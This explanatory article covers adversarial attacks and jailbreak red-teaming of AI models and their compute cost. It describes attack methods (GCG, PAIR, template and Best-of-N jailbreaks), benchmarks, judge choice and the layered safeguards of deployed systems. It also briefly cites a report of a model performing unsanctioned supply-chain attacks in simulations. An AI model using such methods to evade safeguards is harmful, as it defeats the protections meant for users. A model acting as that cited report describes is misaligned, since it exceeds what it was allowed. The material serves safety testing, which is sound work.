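# The cost of adversarial attacks and their use in safety testing of deployed AI models

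## What adversarial attacks are and how they are used to test AI systems

An adversarial attack is an input, or a method for finding inputs, meant to make an AI system behave in a way its makers tried to prevent. Researchers first studied these attacks on classifiers, programs that sort emails into spam and not-spam or photographs into a fixed set of labels, to learn how easily someone could make them give a wrong answer. Developers and outside testers now attack systems built on large language models on purpose, a practice called red-teaming, and use the results as evidence of how well the systems will withstand real attacks.

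Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a cat. An attacker changes every pixel very slightly, and the classifier now outputs "dog", although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Because a classifier is a mathematical function, the attacker can find these changes by computing its gradient. The gradient gives the direction of change for each pixel that most increases the classifier's error, and the attacker follows it in small steps. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, explains that this problem was clearly defined. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label.

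The usual adversarial attack on a language model is a jailbreak, which gets the model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. For example, a model that declines to write malware when a user asks directly may write it when the user puts the same request inside a role-play. Jailbreaks are harder to define precisely because an attacker can use any text, so there is no equivalent of the 3% rule, and whether a reply counts as harmful is a matter of judgement. Text also comes in discrete units called tokens, roughly word fragments, which can't be changed by a small percentage. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes gradient methods so much weaker on language models than on images that people are still better than software at finding the worst inputs.

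How attackers search depends on what they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard distinction between white-box and black-box attackers. White-box attackers have the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and receive outputs. Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token, which an attacker can use to tell whether a failed attempt came close. The cat-to-dog attack is white-box because it needs gradients, while the role-play jailbreak can be done with black-box access because it needs only a chat window.

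### One automated test from start to finish

An automated attack test needs a set of harmful requests, an attack, a target and a judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) combines these in a public framework that is a convenient model of the whole procedure.

A test starts with a set of requests. HarmBench has 510, which its makers wrote by hand after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies. Two hundred are "standard" requests, short pieces of text that need no accompanying document or picture. The makers set 100 of the 510 aside for tuning and ask developers not to tune on the rest, so that attacks and defences are tested on requests they were not tuned on.

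The attack then turns each request into one or more test cases, the text sent to the target. A template attack does this in one step by inserting the request into a ready-made text pattern. An iterative attack repeatedly tries an input and uses the result to improve it.

Next, the target model answers. In HarmBench, the target always outputs its most probable next token, so that the same input gives the same reply every time, and it generates 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change the measured success of an attack by up to 30% under the string-matching measures of earlier work, which made results from different papers nearly impossible to compare.

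The last part of the test is the judge, the model or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. For most requests, HarmBench uses a language model that its makers trained for this purpose. An attack succeeds if the target attempts the harmful task. Malware with a bug in it still counts, because the test measures the target's safeguards rather than its programming skill.

The attack success rate is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Say a tester runs one attack on the 200 standard requests, with one test case for each, and the judge marks 60 of the replies as harmful:

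attack success rate = 60 / 200 = 30%.

That figure needs to be reported with the number of attempts allowed per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate commonly counts a request as broken if any one of the permitted attempts works. A tester who allows ten attempts per request, collects 2,000 replies and finds a single harmful one for each of 60 requests also reports 30%, although the target refused 1,940 times. Allowing more attempts raises the rate even when the attack is no better. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, one attempt gives 1% and 90 attempts give about 60%.

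Real attempts are not independent in this way, and requests differ in difficulty, but the effect is easy to produce. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. One of their three judges, a language model that scored replies against written criteria, found no harmful answers in the baseline run. When they collected 100 replies to each request, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or beside the point. The choice of judge also affected the results. In the same study, one family of attacks scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model as judge. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attack had and which judge scored them.

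### The model and the system around it

HarmBench's main experiments attacked models on their own, but the public uses models as part of larger systems. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which change the model itself, chiefly by training it to refuse, from system-level defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Developers now combine many of these safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed protections trained into the model, checks that run while it generates a reply, signals from the user's account, monitoring and enforcement. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that run beside the main model and block dangerous or potentially dangerous cybersecurity uses.

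A blocked request may still get an answer. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, the system falls back to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, tested without those safeguards, scored much higher. So a tester who gets a helpful answer from Fable 5 has to check which model wrote it.

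An attack on a deployed system must get past all the layers of defense at once. If an attack makes the bare model comply with 30% of requests, and an output filter catches 90% of the harmful replies, the attack's success rate against the whole system is 3%. This calculation assumes that the attack doesn't take the filter into account. An attacker who knows about the filter will look for inputs that get past both layers, so the true rate may be well above 3%. It may also be lower, because a prompt strange enough to confuse the model can be easy for a filter to spot. Testers therefore need to attack the assembled system rather than rely on multiplying the results of separate tests.

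Testing only the assembled system can miss a weak safeguard, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed in late 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. On a set of hazardous biology tasks, every variant with full production safeguards refused every request. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused everything in the same condition. Testing only the full system would have missed that one of its two layers, the model's own refusals, was hardly working. The test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, but tests with jailbreaks can miss a weak layer in the same way. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals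 matter because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and because trusted customers may use the model without them.

The reverse mistake is to read a test of the bare model as a description of the public product. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that it ran the tests with cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the models in public use.

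### Who runs the tests, and what they can see

Developers are the first to test a model and have the most access to it. They have the weights, can compute gradients and can switch off each safeguard in turn. Some attack a model while training it, a method known as adversarial training. Mazeika and colleagues did this with a pool of test cases. An attack kept updating the test cases against the current state of the model, while training pushed the model towards refusing them.

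Developers use adversarial attacks to test models before release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, external testers and an automated search for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most harmful requests in a domain. The search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about eighty data-centre chips running for a year. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

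Outside organisations may also test a model before release, but with less time and less visibility into the system than the developer has. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, on 13 November, four days before the public launch. SecureBio could still learn more than an ordinary black-box tester, because comparing variants showed it which layer had stopped a request.

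Government institutes can get similar arrangements. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how that model behaved in simulated cyber evaluations before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off so that the testers could see what it attempted when nothing intervened. The institute relies on goodwill for this access because it has no legal power to demand it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, summarised press reports that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is a long time for a tester whose whole window may be under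 three weeks.

Once a model is released, anyone can attack it. Independent testers, auditors and bounty hunters (whom developers pay for reporting holes) generally work through the same interface as customers. They send and receive text with every filter running and cannot see which one was triggered. They can still work at scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, with three judge models voting on each apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, though the study concludes that the remaining weakness is greater than the aggregate figures suggest. Other claims are harder to verify, such as an allegation, reported by SecurityWeek shortly after Fable 5 became generally available, that a prompt could jailbreak it. Anthropic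 disputed the allegation.

Outside testers also have to work with models that keep changing. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models silently and patch them against newly reported attacks. The patches protect users, but they can leave a tester unsure which version produced a result and unable to reproduce it a month later. Announced changes can also follow quickly after a launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, already contains new jailbreak evaluations for an update to them. Developers also keep testing after release. OpenAI committed to running automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, and to reproducing, fixing and retesting each reported jailbreak.

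### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The cheapest test is to replay jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. This is the right way to check that old vulnerabilities are still fixed, and it gives a fair picture of the casual user who copies a known jailbreak from the internet. It is a poor measure of robustness, because the developer may have trained the model on those prompts or similar ones, and a filter can learn to recognise their wording. One success proves that a vulnerability exists, but if the whole list fails, the tester still doesn't know whether another input within an attacker's reach would succeed.

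Running a real search helps, but using only one kind of search can mislead in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues adversarially trained a model against GCG, the standard token-search attack, which uses gradients to choose text tokens one at a time. GCG's success rate against the trained model was 5.9%, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, which was much more robust than most models at the time. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, an attacker-model attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Testing with GCG alone would therefore have overstated the new model's robustness. In the full comparison of 18 attack methods and 33 models, no attack worked well on every model and no model withstood every attack.

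In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out how a particular defence operates, then designs or tunes the search to exploit its weak points. Security engineers have long judged defences by how well they withstand someone who has studied them. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

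A low success rate is weaker evidence that a system is robust when the attack itself is weak. Testers therefore want attacks that search for inputs that work, learn from the target's replies and adjust to its defences, but these attacks are expensive to run.

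## Why iterative attacks are expensive

An iterative attack takes more compute than a fixed list of prompts because the tester has to run the target model at every step, often many times. Researchers attacking image classifiers went from one step per image to thousands within six years because attacks with fewer steps kept missing weaknesses.

### From one step to thousands on images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error once, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

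x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the image and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient at each pixel is positive or negative, not its size. The attack needs only one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. With a fairly large ε, it made a handwritten-digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

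Before FGSM, researchers had a reliable attack that solved an optimisation problem for each image. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, it needed so much computation that it was hard to experiment widely with training models on adversarial images. FGSM made that training practical, and after it the same kind of network misclassified only 17.9% of FGSM images.

FGSM relies on the gradient staying roughly the same all the way to the edge of the allowed change. In a deep network the gradient shifts along the way, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

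x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves any pixel further than the limit ε, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, the projection Π brings it back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case of this method. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the common 20-step version, PGD-20, takes about 20 times as much compute as FGSM.

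Testers had some reason to hope that a short attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) would be enough. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

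This turned out to be too optimistic for many of the defences that other researchers went on to publish. PGD uses a fixed step size, and when a classifier is extremely confident the usual loss can have a gradient of practically zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and a fragile model looks robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks:

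- an improved PGD that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, again for nine labels and 100 steps each
- a black-box attack that makes random changes and sends up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack takes as many as 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for one image, while PGD-20 takes 20 steps. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models, all but one had lower accuracy under attack than their makers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 percentage points. One model was still 89.48% accurate under the first of the four attacks but 0% accurate under the second, so a tester who ran only the first would have called it one of the most robust models in the field.

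Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured what this costs. On a standard set of small photographs, PGD-20 took 60 seconds and left an adversarially trained model with 51.14% accuracy. AutoAttack, in the version that aims at each wrong label separately, took 5,970 seconds, about 100 times as long, and brought the accuracy down to 46.12%. A simpler version took 65 times as long as PGD-20. (Gao and colleagues proposed a much faster attack in the same paper.)

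AutoAttack would take even more computation on a more robust model. It runs its four attacks in sequence and stops work on an image as soon as one succeeds. Gao and colleagues calculate that if none ever succeeds, the simpler version takes 109 times as much computation as PGD-20 and the fuller version 440 times as much. Any iterative attack that stops at the first success likewise takes more computation on robust models than on weak ones.

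### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token.

There are also far too many possible token replacements to try them all. Language models have vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 10^89 possible strings of 20 tokens, and 600,000 ways to change just one token in such a string. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) gives this combinatorial search as the reason the best red-teaming methods need so much compute.

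*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, a token-search attack. In each step, GCG computes one gradient and uses it only to shortlist promising replacements. It then runs the target model on each shortlisted candidate to measure how well it actually performs, and starts the next step from the best one. Nearly all of the computation goes into checking candidates that the attack then discards.

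An attacker-model attack such as PAIR does not use gradients. It searches over plausible whole sentences generated by an attacker model, so it needs far fewer attempts than a gradient-based attack, but each attempt requires running the attacker model as well as the target. A template attack does no search and only requires running the target.

### Counting the operations in one step

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the operations in each of these attacks, as the basis for scoring models by what it costs to break them. Their starting point is a standard approximation:

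FLOPs in a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 reflects the model doing about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. For GCG, Ehghaghi and colleagues add 50% to the backward pass to account for ranking replacement tokens, which makes it equal to three forward passes.

Take a target with 7 billion parameters. A plain reply of 250 tokens costs

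2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 TFLOPs.

Now take one GCG step, in which the request and the string under attack come to 100 tokens together and the attack checks 128 candidates. One forward pass over 100 tokens costs 1.4 TFLOPs. The step needs 128 of them for the candidates, plus the equivalent of three for the gradient:

(128 + 3) × 1.4 = 183 TFLOPs.

A single step takes about as much compute as 52 plain replies, and a search of 250 steps takes about as much as 13,000. The gradient accounts for only 2% of this. Halving the number of candidates would nearly halve the compute per step, but the attack might then need more steps.

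These figures leave out the judge. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion parameters, which read about 2,000 tokens per call and scored the reply after every step. That adds 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs, about nine times the cost of the reply it is judging. For PAIR, assume that the attacker model also has 7 billion parameters and reads and writes 500 tokens in each step, which adds 7 TFLOPs. The cost of one step, in TFLOPs, is then:

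| Attack | Search | Attacker model | Target's reply | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 32 | 35.5 |
| PAIR | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 32 | 42.5 |
| GCG | 183 | 0 | 3.5 | 32 | 219 |

GCG costs about six times as much per step as a template attack when both use a judge at every step, and more than 50 times as much when neither does. A tester using GCG can run the judge only at the end, because the loss guides the search. PAIR needs a verdict or a similar signal throughout the search, because its attacker model relies on feedback about whether the last prompt worked.

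The number of steps matters as much as the compute each step takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues capped every attack at 10 steps. With that cap, the template attack and PAIR each took about 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours to run on 200 requests, and GCG took about 3 to 10. Beyer and colleagues took 250 candidates per request from GCG and 25 from PAIR. Based on the table, 25 steps of PAIR with a judge take about as much compute as 300 plain replies, so PAIR needs much less compute than GCG, the other iterative attack.

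A tester can't avoid the wait between steps by buying more chips for one search. The 128 candidates within a step can run in parallel, but each step can't begin until the previous one has finished. More chips help only by letting the tester attack more requests at once. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) ran a gradient-guided token search of up to 512 steps against models that score text. This was its most demanding robustness test, and it took about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip for each model of 3 billion parameters.

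### From one step to a full test

Because no single attack works best on every model, a careful tester runs several. Beyer and colleagues combined six, including GCG, PAIR, a set of human-written templates and a model that generates attack strings. They tried every prompt the six produced, including the intermediate ones, for a total of 727 for each harmful request. They counted a request as broken if any of its prompts worked.

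This took an average of 1,731 seconds on an H100 for each harmful request, or just under half an hour. Sending the request with no attack took one second. (The purpose of the study was to find out whether such cheap tests can predict the results of the expensive one.) For 300 requests and 33 models, the total comes to

1,731 × 300 × 33 / 3,600 ≈ 4,760 GPU-hours,

or one H100 running for 198 days. Each model accounts for about 144 of those hours.

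The total cost depends on the hourly price of a GPU. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper on a different kind of attack, estimates that 76 hours on an H200 cost $75 to $150 at current cloud rates, or about $1 to $2 an hour. If an H100, a slightly older chip, costs $2 an hour, all 33 models would cost about $9,500 and a single model about $290.

A company that trains frontier models can afford these sums. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used almost 150 times as many GPU-hours. For a university group, though, $9,500 is a lot for one round of tests, and Beyer and colleagues describe thorough evaluation as prohibitively expensive in most research settings. Their targets were also small models, which they describe as having fewer than 10 billion parameters. The compute needed to run a target grows in proportion to its size, so a model ten times larger would need about 1,440 GPU-hours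 for the same test. Compute also grows with the length of the replies, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs 20 times as much per attempt as one that replies in 250 tokens.

Other recent studies report costs of the same order. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a single simulation took 70 to 120 GPU-hours, because the attacker, the target and the judge all had to run for 10 to 12 hours. The attacker alone occupied four GPUs. *AgenticRed* (2026), in which a language model designs and refines the attack procedure, used three GPUs for five days per run. Its estimate of $500 to $1,000 at 2025 prices is an upper bound, because other users were sharing the machines. Almost all of the money was spent on keeping the models loaded and available, and only about $10 on queries to the model that designed the procedure.

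Attacks on agents, which are models that search the web or use other tools, can be even more expensive because one attempt may involve many calls to the model. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on search agents, reports that 15 experimental runs took a total of 345 hours, 296,861 API calls (requests to a model over the internet) and about 1.48 billion tokens. The average run took 23 hours and almost 100 million tokens, although the attack went through only three rounds of improvement.

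### Judging, fees and labour

A tester who rents no GPUs still has to pay for tokens. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write that iterative white-box attacks need a lot of computing, while iterative black-box attacks cost money because they use so many tokens. They add that these costs may deter real attackers. That is good for the public, but a tester still needs to know what a determined attacker could do.

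Judging whether attacks worked can account for much of the token cost. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that works entirely through paid APIs. Two runs cost $115.85 in total, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending because three judge models read the full prompt and reply for every sample. Beyer and colleagues used two judges and counted a reply as harmful only if both flagged it. Together, the judges had 21 billion parameters, more than any model they scored. A tester could save money with a smaller judge or a simple search for refusal phrases, but Nguyen and colleagues showed that a different judge can give a completely different success rate. Saving money this way makes little sense after using 144 GPU-hours to find attacks.

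The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate. Beyer and colleagues point out that efficient attacks tend to work only on particular models, and that reliable testing with strong attacks still takes a lot of manual work to adapt the attack to the target. They sometimes had to ask the inventors for a working version just to run a published attack unmodified. They used the recommended settings, so their figure of 1,731 seconds doesn't include any work on adapting the attacks to a particular defence.

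Nasr and colleagues needed that adaptation to break most of the 12 defences they tested. If a specialist charges $100 an hour, which is probably a low estimate, a week of adapting an attack to one model would cost $4,000, about 14 times as much as the $290 of computing. For small models, the scarce resource may therefore be people who know how to attack them, and faster search would solve only part of the problem.

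### Short windows and shared access

Outside testers are also short of time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting much less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* covers safety testing in general, including tests of models' capabilities, but two of the problems it describes directly affect iterative attacks. Bigger tests use ever more computing, and researchers often have to share with other testers a single connection to the model that limits the number of requests.

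Such limits affect iterative attacks most. Beyer and colleagues sent each of their models 727 prompts for each of 300 requests, or 218,100 prompts in total. Sending that many to a new model at 60 prompts a minute would take two and a half days of uninterrupted running, or ten days if four teams shared the connection equally. SecureBio had four days to reach its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. A tester in that position would have to use shorter searches or fewer requests, and would have little time left to study the failures and design a better attack.

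Testers can't simply insist on better conditions. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive tests to this. If he is right, cheaper attacks would let testers do more with the access they have, but would not give them access any earlier.

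Test material adds to the cost. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about a single flaw would cost at least five times as much as all the computing in the study of 33 models. The client's test would measure hacking ability rather than safeguards, but a tester checking whether a jailbroken model gives real help with an attack would need similar material.

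### How the costs multiply

A single test covers one version of one model, in one language, with one set of requests. Developers release models in several versions and change them often, and people use them in dozens of languages. The table below scales up the 144 GPU-hours for one small model. It assumes that every case needs a new search, that a GPU-hour costs $2 and, in the last row, that costs grow in proportion to the model's size.

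| What the tester covers | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, 300 requests in one language | 144 | $290 |
| Four versions of the model | 577 | $1,150 |
| The same in ten languages | 5,770 | $11,500 |
| The same with 300 requests in each of six harm categories | 34,600 | $69,000 |
| The same for a model ten times larger | 346,000 | $692,000 |

The figure in the last row is about half of what OpenAI spent on its search for attacks on GPT-5.6. A tester who reused attacks from one version or language on the next would spend less, but would be less certain of finding the weak points of each.

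A tester may need to test more than four versions, since they may also have to compare variants with different safeguards switched on, as SecureBio did. Some evaluators also want outsiders to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a model could do harm during training or internal tests. Testers who followed that reasoning would also need to test the model at several points in training.

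Harm categories are worth testing separately because they can differ a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computing needed to break one safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment requests among the hardest to get through and cybercrime requests among the easiest. An average over all the categories would have hidden this. The study used 200 requests in six categories, an average of about 33 each. With 33 requests and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so a tester could detect only large differences between categories. With 300 requests, it falls to about 6 points.

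### What testers leave out

Because these factors multiply, testers often attack smaller models. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), a study of attacks in Turkish and English, used smaller versions of its models to minimize GPU requirements. Beyer and colleagues also used only small models and call for further tests of whether their results hold for larger ones. Much of the public evidence about expensive attacks therefore comes from models much smaller than the ones most people use.

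Others use fewer inputs. Croce and Hein tested most of their image classifiers on the whole test set, but used only 1,000 images for one especially slow defence because of the computing it required. Testers of language models also shorten the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues capped theirs at 10 steps, a small fraction of the 250 GCG steps in the larger study. They list as a limitation that a lack of computing may have cut replies short. They ran no adaptive attacks, which they expect would have shown the models to be less robust.

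Testing fewer requests widens the margin of error, but if the tester picks the requests at random, it is as likely to make a model look worse as better. Stopping the search early or not adapting the attack can only lower the success rate, so it makes the model look safer than it is. This error is likely to be largest for well-defended models, because attacks on weakly defended ones succeed within the first few steps anyway.

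## Measuring a model's robustness by what it costs to break

An attack success rate doesn't show how many attempts it took to break a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. In a test that allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as many attempts. In a test that allows five, the rate for the second model is 0%, and it looks unbreakable.

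Security engineers estimate a system's work factor, the computational effort an attacker needs to break it. An attacker can find any ordinary encryption key by trying every possible value. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second needs less than 20 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10^22 years. Engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and ask whether an attack is feasible on a realistic budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues want developers of language models to think the same way, and to try to make attacks take more resources than realistic attackers will spend rather than try to make models refuse every harmful request.

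The comparison with encryption is limited because nobody knows how to calculate the least effort that would break a language model. Testers can only measure what their own attacks cost, and someone with a better attack may break the model for less. A measured cost therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. It also depends on the unit, and testers have used queries to the model, FLOPs, dollars and hours of expert time.

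### Queries

Every black-box attack has to call the target model, and anyone can count the calls. Providers also restrict calls, so an attacker who sends hundreds of harmful prompts may hit rate limits, trigger abuse detection or lose the account. For these reasons, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box attacks by allowing each up to 100 calls per request.

The attack stops at its first success. Every reply counts as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and any calls the attack makes to warm up. The result is a success rate for each budget:

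ASR@B = share of requests broken within B calls to the target.

Calculating this for every B from 1 to 100 gives a curve for each attack, and the ranking of two attacks can change with B. He and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. TAP uses an attacker model to grow and prune a tree of prompts, while Best-of-N keeps sending versions of a request with random changes to the text. With five calls, TAP broke 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N broke 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N broke 96.0% and TAP broke 91.5%. A researcher could make either attack look better by choosing the number of calls. With a single call, one ready-made template did better than both, breaking 62% of requests.

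Simple attacks did surprisingly well across five target models. Best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 90.7% within eight calls. ReNeLLM was the only attack using an attacker model that beat both simple attacks, succeeding on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls.

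Most of these targets were open models, and the simple attacks were much weaker against newer commercial ones. In a second experiment, with 100 other requests, a different judge and a limit of 20 calls, the eight templates succeeded on 33% of requests with GPT-5 and 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Best-of-N succeeded on 7% and 2%.

ReNeLLM's low number of target calls also leaves out the calls to its attacker model, which may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it to the target once. He and colleagues count the two kinds of call separately because an attacker can run an open model privately as often as they like, but every call to the target risks detection. None of the existing attacks that use an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds.

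He and colleagues then built an attack that makes one attacker call for each target call. It broke an average of 81.0% of requests on five models within 20 target calls, using 7.0 attacker calls per request. ReNeLLM broke 57.0% with 18.7 attacker calls per request, and TAP broke 39.2% with 49.6. The new attack broke 85% of requests on GPT-5.

Counting calls treats a prompt of 50 tokens and one of 50,000 as equal. It also ignores work that people did beforehand. The eight templates seem to require few calls partly because their inventors had already searched for wordings that work. He and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and their method doesn't yet cover attacks carried out over a conversation.

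Some public comparisons use the smallest possible attack budget, a single attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, ranks 54 models by the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 it listed 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. Measuring how quickly the risk actually grows would require a test with more attempts.

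### FLOPs

Counting queries leaves out the attacker's own computing, which makes up most of the resources GCG uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues use their operation counts to draw a risk-compute curve, which plots the share of requests broken against the average computing used per request.

In an invented example of how the curve works, a tester runs an attack on ten requests, and the attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step. Two requests break at each step, and the attack stops on each request as soon as that request breaks.

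| Steps allowed | Requests broken | Average compute per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 40% | 18 TFLOPs |
| 3 | 60% | 24 TFLOPs |

Each of the ten requests uses 10 TFLOPs in the first step. Eight are left for the second step, which adds 8 TFLOPs to the average, and six for the third, which adds 6. The main summary figure is the average compute per request when the attack first breaks at least half of them, here 24 TFLOPs. This average includes the four requests that didn't break. The compute per success is higher, at 24 / 0.6 = 40 TFLOPs.

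Ehghaghi and colleagues record an attack's cost as infinite if it doesn't reach 50% within their limit of ten steps, even though it might with more. They therefore also calculate an attack's average efficiency, the risk it gains per TFLOP, which can distinguish between two attacks that both fall short of 50%.

They ran the template attack, PAIR and GCG on ten open models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters. For one model, they only tried GCG strings found on another model. They repeated each test with ten random seeds so that one lucky or unlucky run would not decide the result. The table gives the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to break half of the 200 HarmBench requests for some of the models.

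| Model | GCG | PAIR | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR had a 97% success rate after ten steps and the template attack had 94%, but the template attack reached the halfway point with about 40% less compute. GCG needed more than 17 times as much compute as the template attack and ended with a success rate of 73%.

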